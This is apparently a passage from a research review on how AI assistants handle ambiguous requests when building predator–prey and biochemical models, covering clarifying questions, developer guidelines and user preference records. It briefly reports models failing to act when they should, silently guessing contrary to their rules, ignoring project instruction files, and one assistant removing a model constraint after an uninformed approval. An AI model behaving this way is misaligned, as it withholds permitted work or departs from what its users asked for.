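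To write the optimised prompt, the researchers had a coding agent review 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations for recurring mistakes. They repeated the review in reverse order and kept only the instructions that both reviews produced. The prompt includes rules to raise all the gaps in one message, accept each answer as final, and apply every constraint the user gave. It increased the share of clean conversations by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with no guidance, with little change in accuracy. Conversations took 0.8 to 1.5 extra turns for each wrong assumption avoided. More than half of the conversations on every task still had at least one of the three problems.

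Two of the prompt's rules would conflict for the wolves. The assistant is supposed to apply well-established conventions without asking, but also not to assume the most familiar reading silently, and S + W → 2W is both a convention and the most familiar reading. The prompt also includes an instruction to ask if the choice meaningfully changes the outcome, but the assistant would have to run both versions to know whether it does.

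Some of the gain may also have come from telling GPT-5.4, in both the optimised prompt and the one that required clarification, that the queries were ambiguous. That was true of every query in these tests, but a real assistant also gets many clear requests, and the same prompt could make it ask about those too.

The researchers also tried Intent-Sim, which uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to ask. It samples eight guesses at what the user meant and asks a question if they disagree enough, for instance if they split six to two. This was almost no help. Compared with no guidance, the share of clean conversations fell by 2.2 points on trivia and 0.3 on database queries, and rose by 0.7 on charts.

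The researchers turned each query into one conversation per reading, which affects how far the numbers apply to real users. The 1,142 trivia questions became 3,649 conversations. A model that never asked and always picked one valid reading per question would be right in 1,142 of them, or 31.3%, almost exactly the clean rates of GPT-5.4 and Opus. Real users don't divide evenly between readings, so a default that follows common usage would be right more often.

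The simulated user, however, notices every wrong assumption immediately and says exactly what to change. Kreikemeyer and colleagues' participants could spot wrong assumptions only because they could read reactions, and even they had trouble communicating the correction. For someone who can't read the model, a wrong assumption is far more serious than it is in these tests, where it takes up only one turn.

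### Offering several readings at once

Unlike Dutta and colleagues, Saparina and Lapata tested replies that contain several answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to return up to five answers, each labelled with the interpretation behind it. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

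They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For an ambiguous request, the score is the share of valid answers that the reply contains:

recall = correct answers given / valid answers

For a clear request, it is the share of the reply that is correct:

precision = correct answers given / all answers given

If a request has two valid answers, giving one scores 0.5 and giving both scores 1. If it has only one valid answer, adding an invalid one lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. The training data need to contain only the valid answers, not written interpretations or clarifying questions.

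On ambiguous database queries from Ambrosia, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1% of the time. The same model scored 3.8% when the researchers only prompted it to list interpretations, and a model about 60 times larger scored 18.3%. On a second set of queries not used in training, the trained model scored 49.1% and the larger model 38.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.8% on the first set but only 9.1% on the second.

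The main drawback was extra answers to clear questions. About a quarter of the answers to clear database queries were wrong or unnecessary, as were 59% in a test with questions about a text passage. The labels were mostly accurate. Three people checked 172 pairs and judged that the interpretation fitted the answer in over 90% of them. But some queries didn't match their labels. A modelling assistant could similarly label a network "wolves don't multiply" when it contains S + W → 2W, which would be worse than no label for a user who can't read the reaction.

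Comparing the average time users lose under each option gives a rough idea of when to offer several models. Suppose one reading has probability 0.8, another has 0.15, and comparing the two models takes the user 1 minute. If the remaining 5% of users, who meant something else, lose 30 minutes, offering both models takes 2.5 minutes on average. That is much less than the 6 minutes lost by guessing silently, and slightly more than the 2 minutes taken by a question that always gets the right answer. Users may find it easier to choose between two population curves than between two abstract descriptions, especially if they have never thought about conversion efficiency.

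Listing every possible model becomes impractical as the number of open choices grows. Four yes-or-no choices, about as many as the wolf sentence leaves open, give 16 models, but an assistant can settle them with four questions. Saparina and Lapata found that five readings were enough for most cases in existing datasets, and they suggest that clarifying questions may be better for requests with more readings.

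### When every reading leads to the same decision

A computer can compare 16 models even if the user doesn't want to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule that relies on such comparisons and doesn't need p. For each possibility m that the request leaves open, let Γ(m) be the set of acceptable actions. The assistant should act if

⋂ Γ(m) ≠ ∅

that is, if at least one action is acceptable whichever possibility is true. If every possibility has an acceptable action but they share none, the assistant should ask. If the user's requirements contradict each other, it should propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

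Their example is a group choosing an apartment. If the same apartment comes out best however the group ranks two others, the assistant doesn't need to ask about that ranking. If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, asking about preferences won't help, and the assistant should suggest relaxing one of the limits.

For a modelling assistant, this is the earlier test of whether all plausible readings give the modeller the same answer. In the cull example, the assistant can pick either conversion rate, but it has to ask about births if a kill might add no wolves. The rule is strict, because even a very unlikely reading can force a question. Whoever applies it must first decide which readings to admit, and the terms "valid" and "plausible" in the formal definitions raise the same problem.

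Li and colleagues tested four language models on 4,320 tasks in matched pairs. Each pair had one task where the right choice was to act and one where it was to ask or to relax a constraint. GPT-6-Astra chose correctly on 92.6% of tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it should have acted. It failed to act on 14% of those tasks and chose wrongly on fewer than 1% of the others. Most of Claude 5 Sonnet's errors (468 of 551) also came on tasks where it should have acted.

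Dutta and colleagues saw the opposite, with models answering at once and hardly asking anything. The difference may come from newer models or from the task, but the prompt is a likely cause, because Li and colleagues gave the models four named options, two of which were ways of asking (about preferences or about the objective). The prompt's wording clearly affected results within their study. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both halves of a pair right 76.7% of the time with the original prompt and 98.3% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. A developer whose assistant asks too much should probably look at the prompt before retraining the model.

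### Showing a result and revising it

The discussion so far has assumed that users know what they want, but people often discover this only when they see a result they don't like. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) studied this in *Let's Have a Conversation*, using a simplified version of a real problem, the choice of school start times in San Francisco. Ten schools can each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules.

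The researchers used GPT-4.1 to simulate 436 parents, principals and other stakeholders. Each gives a different weight to the start time at one school, the number of pupils who start at the same time (which determines how many buses the district needs), and the average change from the current timetable. Half speak vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half give figures. The assistant, also GPT-4.1, proposes a schedule, then adjusts its optimisation model after the stakeholder responds.

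With a single exchange, the assistant found the best schedule for the stakeholder 16.7% of the time. This rose to 26.3% when the researchers told stakeholders to share everything at the start, and to 65.1% in a full conversation, which took 6.5 turns on average. In full conversations, stakeholders who gave figures got the best schedule more often than vague ones (73.4% against 56.9%), but they got it only 33.5% of the time when they had to put everything in one message.

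Drossman and colleagues conclude that conversation lets people discover their preferences. But their simulated stakeholders had a full table of their preferences from the start and a tool that checked each proposed schedule against it, so they didn't have to discover what they wanted, though they had trouble expressing it.

Some of the improvement may also come from having more attempts, because the researchers scored the best schedule found at any point in the conversation. The assistant ran its optimisation about six times per conversation. Six independent attempts with a 16.7% chance each would succeed at least once in about 67% of cases, close to the 65.1% the researchers observed. This comparison is rough because attempts for the same stakeholder aren't independent, but the study didn't test giving the assistant several attempts without feedback.

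A comparison between two versions of the checking tool provides better evidence that feedback helps. One told the stakeholder only whether a schedule was the best possible, and the other also identified which wishes it failed to meet. Among vague speakers, success rose from 44.0% with the simple version to 69.7% with the detailed one. This suggests that a modelling assistant should display results in a form that helps users see what is wrong, such as a plot of both populations alongside the new reaction.

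A user's approval doesn't guarantee that a change is correct, though. One version of the assistant, which wrote its own code, offered a simulated principal the option of leaving some schools without a start time. The principal agreed, not realizing that this would break the model, and the assistant dropped the requirement that every school have one. The researchers prevented such errors in another version by giving it a small set of fixed operations, such as forbidding a start time or capping the average change. This version succeeded in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the one that wrote code.

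### What developers tell their assistants to do

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. When a request is unclear, the October 2025 version tells the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. The assistant should presume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When it acts on its own, for instance by deleting files or buying tickets, it should lean towards caution and keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low.

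These instructions are close to the cost rule without the numbers. A stated guess is fine when a mistake would do little harm, and caution is appropriate when C is large. OpenAI also warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything out of habit, a problem the simple rule ignores. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant lists its plan, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections once before booking anything.

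OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. For this update, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, and some unspecified small edits, but no changes about unclear requests.

The document's instructions differ in force. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists an earlier version's rule about stating assumptions and asking questions as a "guideline". Developers and users can override a guideline, even implicitly. A system prompt like the Rostock group's "Do not provide any explanation" would therefore take precedence over the rule, and the assistant would have to guess silently.

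*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's rules, which are shorter. It says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, taking it neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The document doesn't define genuine ambiguity or give a threshold. An assistant could therefore use this passage to justify building S + W → W at once if it considers that the most plausible reading, or asking first if it also knows the Lotka–Volterra model.

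Anthropic's wording favours questions somewhat more than OpenAI's, but the two companies' models behaved almost identically in Dutta and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.6 made slightly more wrong assumptions than GPT-5.4 on trivia and asked fewer repeated questions. Nearly every query had several valid readings, so answering immediately fits poorly with an instruction to ask about genuine ambiguity.

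It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's rule, which allows a model to guess if it states the guess. The researchers told the models to mention their assumptions in the trivia task, so many of the wrong guesses may have been stated openly. For database queries and charts, they told the models not to give explanations. OR-Clarify gives clearer evidence that models depart from the rules, because they made unstated assumptions even though their whole task was to ask questions.

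OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to grade responses to 596 prompts and found that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of cases, up from 72% for GPT-4o. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests and leave out agents that carry out tasks on their own, so the results don't show how often a deployed agent stops to ask. Guo and Wolfe also don't give a separate score for unclear requests. Any such score would be very rough, because the prompts cover 225 points in the document, with fewer than three prompts per point on average.

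## How can users state their modelling preferences in advance?

A user who always wants hunting to include breeding could tell the assistant once instead of answering the same question in every session. A standing choice of this kind is a modelling preference. It only helps if it settles what the description leaves open, and Dutta and colleagues give three conditions that a set of preferences for an ambiguous query must meet:

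- It is complete. The items together leave one solution, and without any one of them the query would be ambiguous again.
- It is non-redundant. Removing or changing any item would change the solution.
- Each item settles a separate point, although some points only come up because of an earlier answer.

Users can leave out anything they don't care about, and the assistant may then make any reasonable assumption. This keeps the list finite even if the query has infinitely many solutions.

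The conditions apply to a single query. A standing preference also needs a scope, because the assistant will have to apply it to sentences the user did not anticipate.

### A record for predators and prey

A short preference record for predator–prey work might read:

1. These rules apply when one species kills and eats another and the model tracks both populations.
2. Predation converts one prey into one new predator (prey + predator → 2 predator) unless I say otherwise.
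3. Hunts follow mass action. If I give no number, use a named constant.
4. If a separate sentence covers predator births, a hunt only removes the prey.

Here is how it would work for three sentences, with S for sheep, W for wolves and F for farmers:

| Sentence | What the record settles | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A wolf hunts a sheep." | Products and rate law | S + W → 2W |
| "A wolf hunts a sheep, and one kill in ten leads to a pup." | Rate law only | S + W → 2W (10%), S + W → W (90%) |
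| "Farmers hunt wolves in winter." | Nothing | F + W → F, from the ordinary meaning of the sentence |

Farmers kill wolves but don't eat them, so rule 1 excludes the third sentence. An assistant that applied the record to every use of "hunt" would write F + W → 2F, meaning that each wolf killed is replaced by a new farmer.

Only rules 2 and 3 affect how the first sentence is interpreted. Without rule 2, the products are ambiguous again, and without rule 3, the rate could follow mass action or Michaelis–Menten. Rules 1 and 4 change nothing there, so they are redundant for that query by Dutta and colleagues' conditions. They matter for other sentences. For example, rule 4 prevents double counting when "Fed wolves have pups" appears later in the description.

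The instruction "Use the Lotka–Volterra model" fails the third condition, although it is shorter. It sets the products of a hunt, the rate law, sheep births and wolf deaths together, so a user who wants only one kill in ten to produce a new wolf would have to override part of it.

### Conversion rules in the prompt

The simplest way to give an assistant such a record is to put it in the prompt. *Automatic Generation of SBML Kinetic Models from Natural Language Texts Using GPT* (Maeda and Kurata, 2023) does this for biochemistry with a system called KinModGPT. Its prompt includes a table that pairs phrases with reactions. For example, "X degrades (or decays)" is paired with a reaction that removes X. The language model uses the table to translate a description into Antimony, a compact modelling language. Ordinary software then converts the Antimony into SBML, the standard file format for such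 models.

The researchers tested KinModGPT on four descriptions, from a single decaying protein to the heat shock response of *E. coli*, which has 50 reactions. With GPT-4 and an older model, text-davinci-003, all four results were valid and matched the descriptions. When the researchers asked three GPT models to write SBML directly, none of the 12 files was valid. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the table, because KinModGPT also let the models write in a much simpler language than SBML.

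Kreikemeyer and colleagues adapted the prompt to their own notation, with six rules, and tried it with GPT-4o on their 62 biochemical test descriptions. It scored 59 out of 62 (95.2%). The prompt also contained worked examples, including one that showed how to write a chain reaction, which the table doesn't cover, so the score can't be attributed to the rules alone.

Most of the six rules are what a biochemist would expect anyway. The score therefore shows that GPT-4o could apply the conventions, but not that a written rule can overcome a strong learned default. A better test would give the assistant S + W → W as the rule for hunting in half the runs and S + W → 2W in the other half, then check whether the output changes with the rule.

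A rule table's main attraction is that users can edit it. Maeda and Kurata used an irreversible rate law for enzymes in one of their models, but they note that modellers could switch to a reversible one by changing a text file. The Rostock group would have to generate new data and retrain the fine-tuned Mistral model to change one of its conventions.

Maeda and Kurata acknowledge that their table includes only some biochemical reactions, so the assistant has to fall back on its defaults for anything else. A table of phrases also has no natural place to specify which cases a row applies to. For example, a row that pairs "X hunts Y" with Y + X → 2X would apply to the farmers as well as the wolves.

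### Showing the convention instead

Few-shot examples let users show a convention without describing it. A user could add one pair to the prompt, such as the sentence "A fox hunts a hare" and the reaction Hare + Fox → 2 Fox. The Rostock tests showed that models learn a lot from such pairs.

But one example fits many rules. This one is compatible with "every kill adds a predator", "every meal adds an animal" and "foxes breed when they hunt". A second pair in which farmers shoot foxes and do not multiply would rule out the first rule, but it would not settle how to model mosquitoes, which feed without killing their hosts. Users need to choose examples close to where their convention stops applying, so they need to know where that is.

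Examples are also a weak way to state a preference if something else in the prompt conflicts with them. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical function and asked for a value on which the two disagreed, so the answer showed which description the model had followed. They tested 550 conflicts, swapping the order of the descriptions and the format of each so that neither order nor format could explain the result.

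| Conflict | How often models followed the format named first |
| --- | --- |
| Formal notation against plain language | 87.5% |
| Notation within a sentence against plain language | 86.8% |
| Plain language against examples | 77.8% |
| Formal notation against examples | 93.0% |

Models differed most in how they treated examples. When examples conflicted with plain language, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 55.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 3.0%. The percentages leave out answers that matched neither description.

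A preference record should therefore include the reaction as well as the words, as rule 2 does. A sentence containing notation did about as well as notation alone, and it is easier for a colleague to read. The evidence is indirect, though, because both descriptions in these tests had equal status, neither was a user's standing preference, and the tasks were mostly mathematical.

### Choosing from a menu

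A user can also pick a convention from a list and leave its application to ordinary code. INDRA, which Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017), in *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, introduced for processes inside cells, works in three steps:

1. A language-processing program reads a sentence such as "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2", which means that one protein attaches a phosphate group to another.
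2. INDRA stores the content as a "Statement" with fields for the enzyme, the target and the site. Any detail that the sentence leaves out stays blank.
3. An assembler expands the Statement into reactions, following a policy that the user has selected.

Gyori and colleagues describe four policies for this sentence. Below, ERK-P is ERK with the phosphate attached, and ATP is the molecule that supplies the phosphate.

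| Policy | What happens | Rules | Free parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step, mass action | MEK + ERK → MEK + ERK-P | 1 | 1 |
| One-step, Michaelis–Menten | The same reaction, with a rate that levels off | 1 | 2 |
| Two-step | MEK and ERK bind reversibly, then separate into MEK and ERK-P | 2 | 3 |
| ATP-dependent | MEK binds ERK and ATP separately before releasing ERK-P | 3 | 5 |

A model of a drug that competes with ATP needs the last policy, because the others leave ATP out. But the most detailed policy isn't always the best, because extra parameters make the whole set harder to estimate from data. With one-step mass action, the enzyme never saturates, which is unrealistic but may not matter in a large network.

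According to INDRA's documentation, users can set one policy for the whole model or a different one for each type of Statement, with a default for any type without its own policy. In 2017 they couldn't set a policy for an individual Statement, but the code published with the documentation now allows it. INDRA processes the user's entries in order, so an entry for all phosphorylations replaces, without warning, one listed earlier for a particular phosphorylation.

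This method is far more reliable than a prompt for the points it covers, because code expands the Statement and applies the selected policy every time. Two users can also compare their settings line by line.

A policy can also turn previously harmless gaps in a description into problems. *Model complexity, context specification and assembly policies*, a worked example on notebook.community, describes a cancer drug that binds the protein RAF. RAF phosphorylates MEK, which phosphorylates ERK. The one-step policy produces four rules and the two-step policy produces eight. The eight rules generate 19 reactions and allow all four molecules to bind together in one complex, which the description neither mentions nor excludes. When the text specifies that RAF acts only when the drug is not bound to it, and that MEK acts only when it is phosphorylated and no longer bound to RAF, seven reactions remain.

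No policy can correct INDRA's interpretation of a sentence when it differs from what the user meant. Gyori and colleagues found that "ATM phosphorylates itself" gave a model in which each molecule modifies only itself. The real protein modifies other copies of itself, and only a model with that mechanism produced the oscillations they were looking for. INDRA can also fail to read a description at all. It returned a model for only about 42% of the Rostock group's 62 biochemical descriptions, and none of those models was fully correct. Kreikemeyer and colleagues attribute this mainly to INDRA's different purpose, since it is designed for descriptions with particular wording.

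A modern assistant could combine the two approaches. The language model would extract a statement such as predation(wolf, sheep), with a field for offspring that is left blank unless the text mentions any. Code would then expand the statement according to the user's policy, such as "kill only", "one new predator per kill" or "one new predator per n kills". The language model could no longer choose the convention for the user, but it could still fill in the wrong field, as the Rostock assistant probably would have with "reproduces afterwards".

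### Restricting the language

Users can write in a controlled language, a restricted form of English whose rules give every sentence a single meaning. *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* sets out such rules for Attempto Controlled English. "A customer enters a card with a code" means that the customer uses the code to enter the card, because a phrase like "with a code" always modifies the verb. A pronoun such as "it" refers to the most recent suitable noun. Under that rule, the "it" in P4's sentence about protein C would refer to the receptor, the last noun before the pronoun.

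Some of these rules would affect a reaction network. In ACE, "Two wolves hunt a sheep" describes one hunt by a pair, while "Each of two wolves hunts a sheep" describes two hunts. If the sheep dies and the wolves don't breed, the pair's hunt is 2W + S → 2W. Its mass-action rate grows roughly with the square of the number of wolves, so doubling the wolves makes sheep die about four times as fast, compared with twice as fast if wolves hunt alone.

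The rules don't settle the original question, however. In ACE, "A wolf hunts a sheep" means that there is a wolf, there is a sheep, and the wolf hunts the sheep. Whether the wolf then breeds is a question of ecology that can't be answered by rules of grammar.

A controlled language for a particular field can do more. *An Intuitive Automated Modelling Interface for Systems Biology* (Kahramanoğulları, Cardelli and Caron, 2009) presents one for biochemistry, built from three basic events that each have a fixed translation. Molecules can associate, dissociate or transform. An ecological version could require every predation sentence to end with the number of new predators, but users would then always have to write the way P2 and P5 eventually did.

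### Filling in a template

Scientists already describe agent-based models, such as those built in NetLogo, using a standard template called ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"). It has several sections, including ones for the model's purpose, its entities, the order of events and the starting conditions. The submodels section contains the rules or equations for behaviour, so a complete entry on hunting would include what happens to the wolf.

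ODD gives each decision a fixed place, so a reader can notice when one is missing, but the user still has to make the decision. A user who writes "wolves hunt sheep" under submodels has filled in the section without resolving the ambiguity. Each ODD description also covers just one model, although a research group could save its usual hunting entry and paste it into the next description.

*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends the template to simulations in which language models play the agents. It adds five sections, which cover how the agents store and use information, their identities, the language model's settings, exactly how each prompt is built and how the modeller validated the results. It also lists two other extensions from 2026, vODD-DD for visual documentation and VISA for descriptions that a machine can reproduce.

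To show that such details matter, the researchers rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and score points for matching. The original instructions treat the language model as an outside observer who predicts a player's choice. With this framing, 7 of 20 runs ended on the letter that the agents individually favoured. When the researchers addressed the model as a player instead, all 20 runs did, and the agents reached agreement three times as fast. Six other changes made no detectable difference. The original paper states the observer framing, but a reader could easily overlook it.

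Assistants can also use ODD as input. Downes and colleagues describe YuLan-OneSim, a system that has a language model write an ODD description and then generates a simulation from it. These descriptions don't specify how to assemble each agent's prompt, so that is determined later by templates in the code. A description format like ODD prevents silent assumptions only about the things it has a section for.

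### Instruction files, and whether assistants obey them

Many assistants let users save custom instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. Programming assistants also accept instructions for a whole project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 public repositories, describes the two main files for these instructions, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Projects use them to tell an assistant what a human contributor would learn from colleagues, such as which commands to run and when a change counts as finished. A modelling group could put its preference record in such a file.

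This is the most convenient method, but an assistant may not follow the file. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared instructions from 268 repositories with what programming assistants had submitted. Average compliance with the 2,053 checkable instructions was 59.8%. For most instructions, assistants either always complied or never did.

That pattern is easier to manage than the average suggests. If an assistant followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, it would interpret all ten predation sentences in a description as intended in less than 1% of cases (0.6¹⁰). If it always follows some instructions and never follows others, a user can find out which by testing the file on a few sample sentences. The test should include a preference that goes against the assistant's default, because otherwise the assistant might produce the right reaction without using the file. Users should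 repeat the test after every update.

It isn't clear that these files help overall. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which the files tended to make assistants less successful at programming tasks and raised running costs by more than 20%. Common advice is to keep the file under about 300 lines or to put instructions at the end of the prompt, but no controlled comparison had tested either suggestion when that paper appeared. A four-line record is unlikely to do much harm, but a file that covers every convention in a department might.

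An assistant can translate a description wrongly even when it has been given the right reading. After Dutta and colleagues' simulated user corrected GPT-5.4, its final answers were correct in only 63–69% of cases, depending on the task. A preference record removes ambiguity but doesn't prevent such mistakes, so users still need to check the output.

### Which source should win?

An assistant with a preference record has up to four sources for each decision. A sensible order is:

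1. the current text;
2. the user's stated preferences;
3. the convention of the field;
4. the assistant's learned default.

The assistant should go through the list separately for each open point. For example, in the description "Wolves hunt sheep, and one kill in ten leads to a pup. Sheep breed.", the text determines the products of a hunt, and the record determines the rate law. The record doesn't cover sheep births, but by convention a population with no stated limit grows in proportion to its size, which gives S → 2S. The default determines only the names of the constants.

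The current text comes first because it is about this model, while the user wrote the record with other models in mind. Conventions come before defaults because colleagues share them and can look them up, whereas a default can change when the assistant is updated. The assistant learned most conventions in the same training as its defaults, so the two are hard to tell apart unless somebody has written the convention down. If the assistant has only its default to go on for a point that could change the user's conclusions, it should ask the user.

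A preference is hardest to apply when it contradicts the text. "A wolf kills a sheep" doesn't contradict rule 2, because it doesn't mention offspring, so the rule applies. If the description adds that the pack stays the same size, it contradicts the rule, and the assistant should write S + W → W and tell the user that it has departed from the recorded preference.

An assistant can sometimes satisfy both a user's recorded preference and a description that seems to conflict with it. Suppose the record requires births and deaths to be in separate reactions, but the description reads "each kill turns a sheep into a wolf". The assistant can write S + W → W and S + W → 2W + S, which with equal rate constants match the single reaction S + W → 2W on average. It should mention the change if the user plans to run stochastic simulations.

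For other conflicts, the assistant should ask the user. For instance, a user may have pasted a description from somebody else's paper, and the paper states that wolf numbers stay constant. The user might want to reproduce that model or to rebuild it with the usual conventions, and the order of precedence can't determine which.

Current models may not follow this order. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that formal notation, which makes a preference easy to follow, could also make it hard to override. This is a risk when the record contains S + W → 2W, because the description that contradicts it is usually in plain language. A line in the record such as "the description always takes precedence" may help. A stronger safeguard is to have the assistant quote, next to each hunting reaction, either the rule it applied or the words in the description that overrode it. Users could then check the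 choice without rereading the whole model.

### Preferences that users don't know they have

All of these methods require users to know what they want before they start, and users often don't. For instance, an ecologist who sees S + W → 2W as the only plausible reading would not think to write it down.

Gyori and colleagues had a similar problem when they built a model from a few sentences based on a published diagram of how the protein p53 responds to damaged DNA. For one kind of damage, the level of active p53 should rise and fall repeatedly, but in their model it didn't. Adding sentences about what switches off two other proteins didn't fix this. The level oscillated only after they also added that another protein, ATM, activates itself. The scientists who made the diagram knew about the missing inhibitory reactions and had probably left them out for clarity, so a list written beforehand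 would probably have omitted them too.

*LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trip-planning system that lets users refine their preferences as they go, so they don't need a complete list at the start. A user might begin with a vague wish to see the art of Paris. The language model suggests places and scores each one, giving, for example, five points to a museum and one to a market. An optimisation program then finds the best route within the time limit. The user looks at the result, changes the wishes and runs the system again. In a user study, the resulting plans were better than those people made with conventional tools or by prompting a language model themselves.

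Preference records suit trip planning better than modelling, because travellers can tell whether they like a route, while different conversion rates can give equally believable population curves. The right rate also depends partly on facts that a preference record doesn't contain. Once an inaccurate rate is recorded, it will appear in every later model as though the user had approved it.

Users can't list every preference in advance, but they don't need to. Dutta and colleagues' queries needed only 1.2 to 1.6 preferences each on average, depending on the dataset, although a full ecological model would need more. A menu also helps, because an ecologist who wouldn't think to specify what a hunt produces can still choose between "kill only" and "kill and breed". The record of preferences can start with a single line and grow whenever the user corrects a model, provided the user confirms each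 new rule and its scope before the assistant saves it.

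## Can an assistant learn a user's preferences from past work?

Users reveal modelling preferences whenever they correct an assistant, so the assistant could in principle build the preference record itself. Kreikemeyer and colleagues suggested learning from past interactions as a future improvement but didn't build it. None of the studies cited here has tested preference learning with scientific modellers, so the evidence comes from other tasks, such as writing emails, editing medical notes, booking flights and solving optimisation problems.

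### What there is to learn from

The clearest evidence of a user's preference is their answer to an earlier question from the assistant. If the assistant asked whether a kill leads to a new wolf and the user said yes, it is clear which choice the answer settles. A correction such as "the wolf should also reproduce" is almost as clear, but the user might mean every predator or only this wolf. The user's older models may contain dozens of examples, but often without the descriptions they were built from. Without those descriptions, the assistant can see that the user writes S + W → 2W, but not that "hunts" is the user's word for it.

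An assistant could learn preferences from the edits users already make to generated models. These edits are exact, but they don't include the user's reasons. Suppose the assistant writes S + W → 2W, and the user changes the reaction so that only one kill in ten adds a wolf. The user may model all predators this way, or may have field data for this particular pack. In the second case, the assistant shouldn't apply the change to other models.

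Doctors' edits suggest that this problem is common. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor may have added something the patient said outside the recording.

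The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on edited hospital summaries. Real edits aren't public, so they had GPT-5.5 simulate them by revising each draft to match a clinician's summary. After training, the models covered more of what clinicians considered important, but they also made more unsupported statements. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Undoing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of this damage. A modelling assistant trained on edits based on private field data could learn to invent conversion rates in the same way.

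But the same filter would remove modelling preferences. The description doesn't say whether wolves multiply, so it can't support an edit that decides this either way. Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's habits, so their method is meant to learn what is generally correct and discard individual preferences. Those habits were hard to identify. Their labelling program agreed with experts on whether an edit was general or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts themselves were unanimous in 16.

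### Where to store a preference

An assistant can store what it learns as a written preference, as examples for the prompt or in its weights. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, compared written preferences with examples in an early experiment. Their method, CIPHER, works like this:

1. The assistant drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits it.
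2. If the edits are substantial, a language model writes a short preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The assistant saves this preference with a numerical representation of the source document.
4. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their preferences and adds the result to the prompt.

GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. It wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for instance, and questions and answers for film reviews. Over 200 rounds, the researchers counted the tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. These are the totals for the best version of each method:

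| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One learned preference for all documents | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Learned preferences from similar documents (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Applying a single preference to every type of document made summaries worse than learning no preferences. Examples helped with summaries but hardly with emails, and they made prompts much longer. Prompt length would matter less for modelling corrections, since each is only a sentence and a reaction.

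Fine-tuning makes more sense for conventions that many people share. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the edits that writing and coding assistants collect. It allows the data to come from one user or many, and warns that later users may want something different. Gao and colleagues avoided fine-tuning because a separate model for every user would be expensive and could lose the benefit of earlier safety testing. One modeller is also unlikely to supply enough data, since the Rostock group used 800 pairs to teach Mistral their conventions.

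### How many corrections should it take?

Suppose an assistant initially believes that a new user wants predation to add predators 10% of the time. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, can represent this belief. Its two parameters, a and b, give it a mean of a/(a + b). *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) also uses a Beta distribution, for the share of heads from a biased coin.

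Each time the user asks for a new predator, a rises by 1. Each time the user asks for only a kill, b rises by 1. After n corrections that all ask for a new predator, the probability that the user will want one next time is

(a + n) / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 9) and Beta(0.2, 1.8) both start at 10%, but they change at very different speeds:

| Corrections | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.2, 1.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
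| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 5 | 40% | 74% |
| 8 | 50% | 82% |
| 9 | 53% | 84% |

The user has to make nine corrections before S + W → 2W becomes the likelier reading under Beta(1, 9), but only two under Beta(0.2, 1.8). The sum a + b measures the strength of the default, which is equivalent to ten earlier cases under the first prior and two under the second. A developer who checks only which reaction the assistant writes for a new user would miss this difference.

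How strong a default should be depends on how much users differ. If most ecologists want a new predator about 10% of the time, one correction is probably an exception, and a strong default is sensible. But if one ecologist in ten always wants a new predator and the others never do, a single correction is strong evidence of that user's preference, and the default should be weak.

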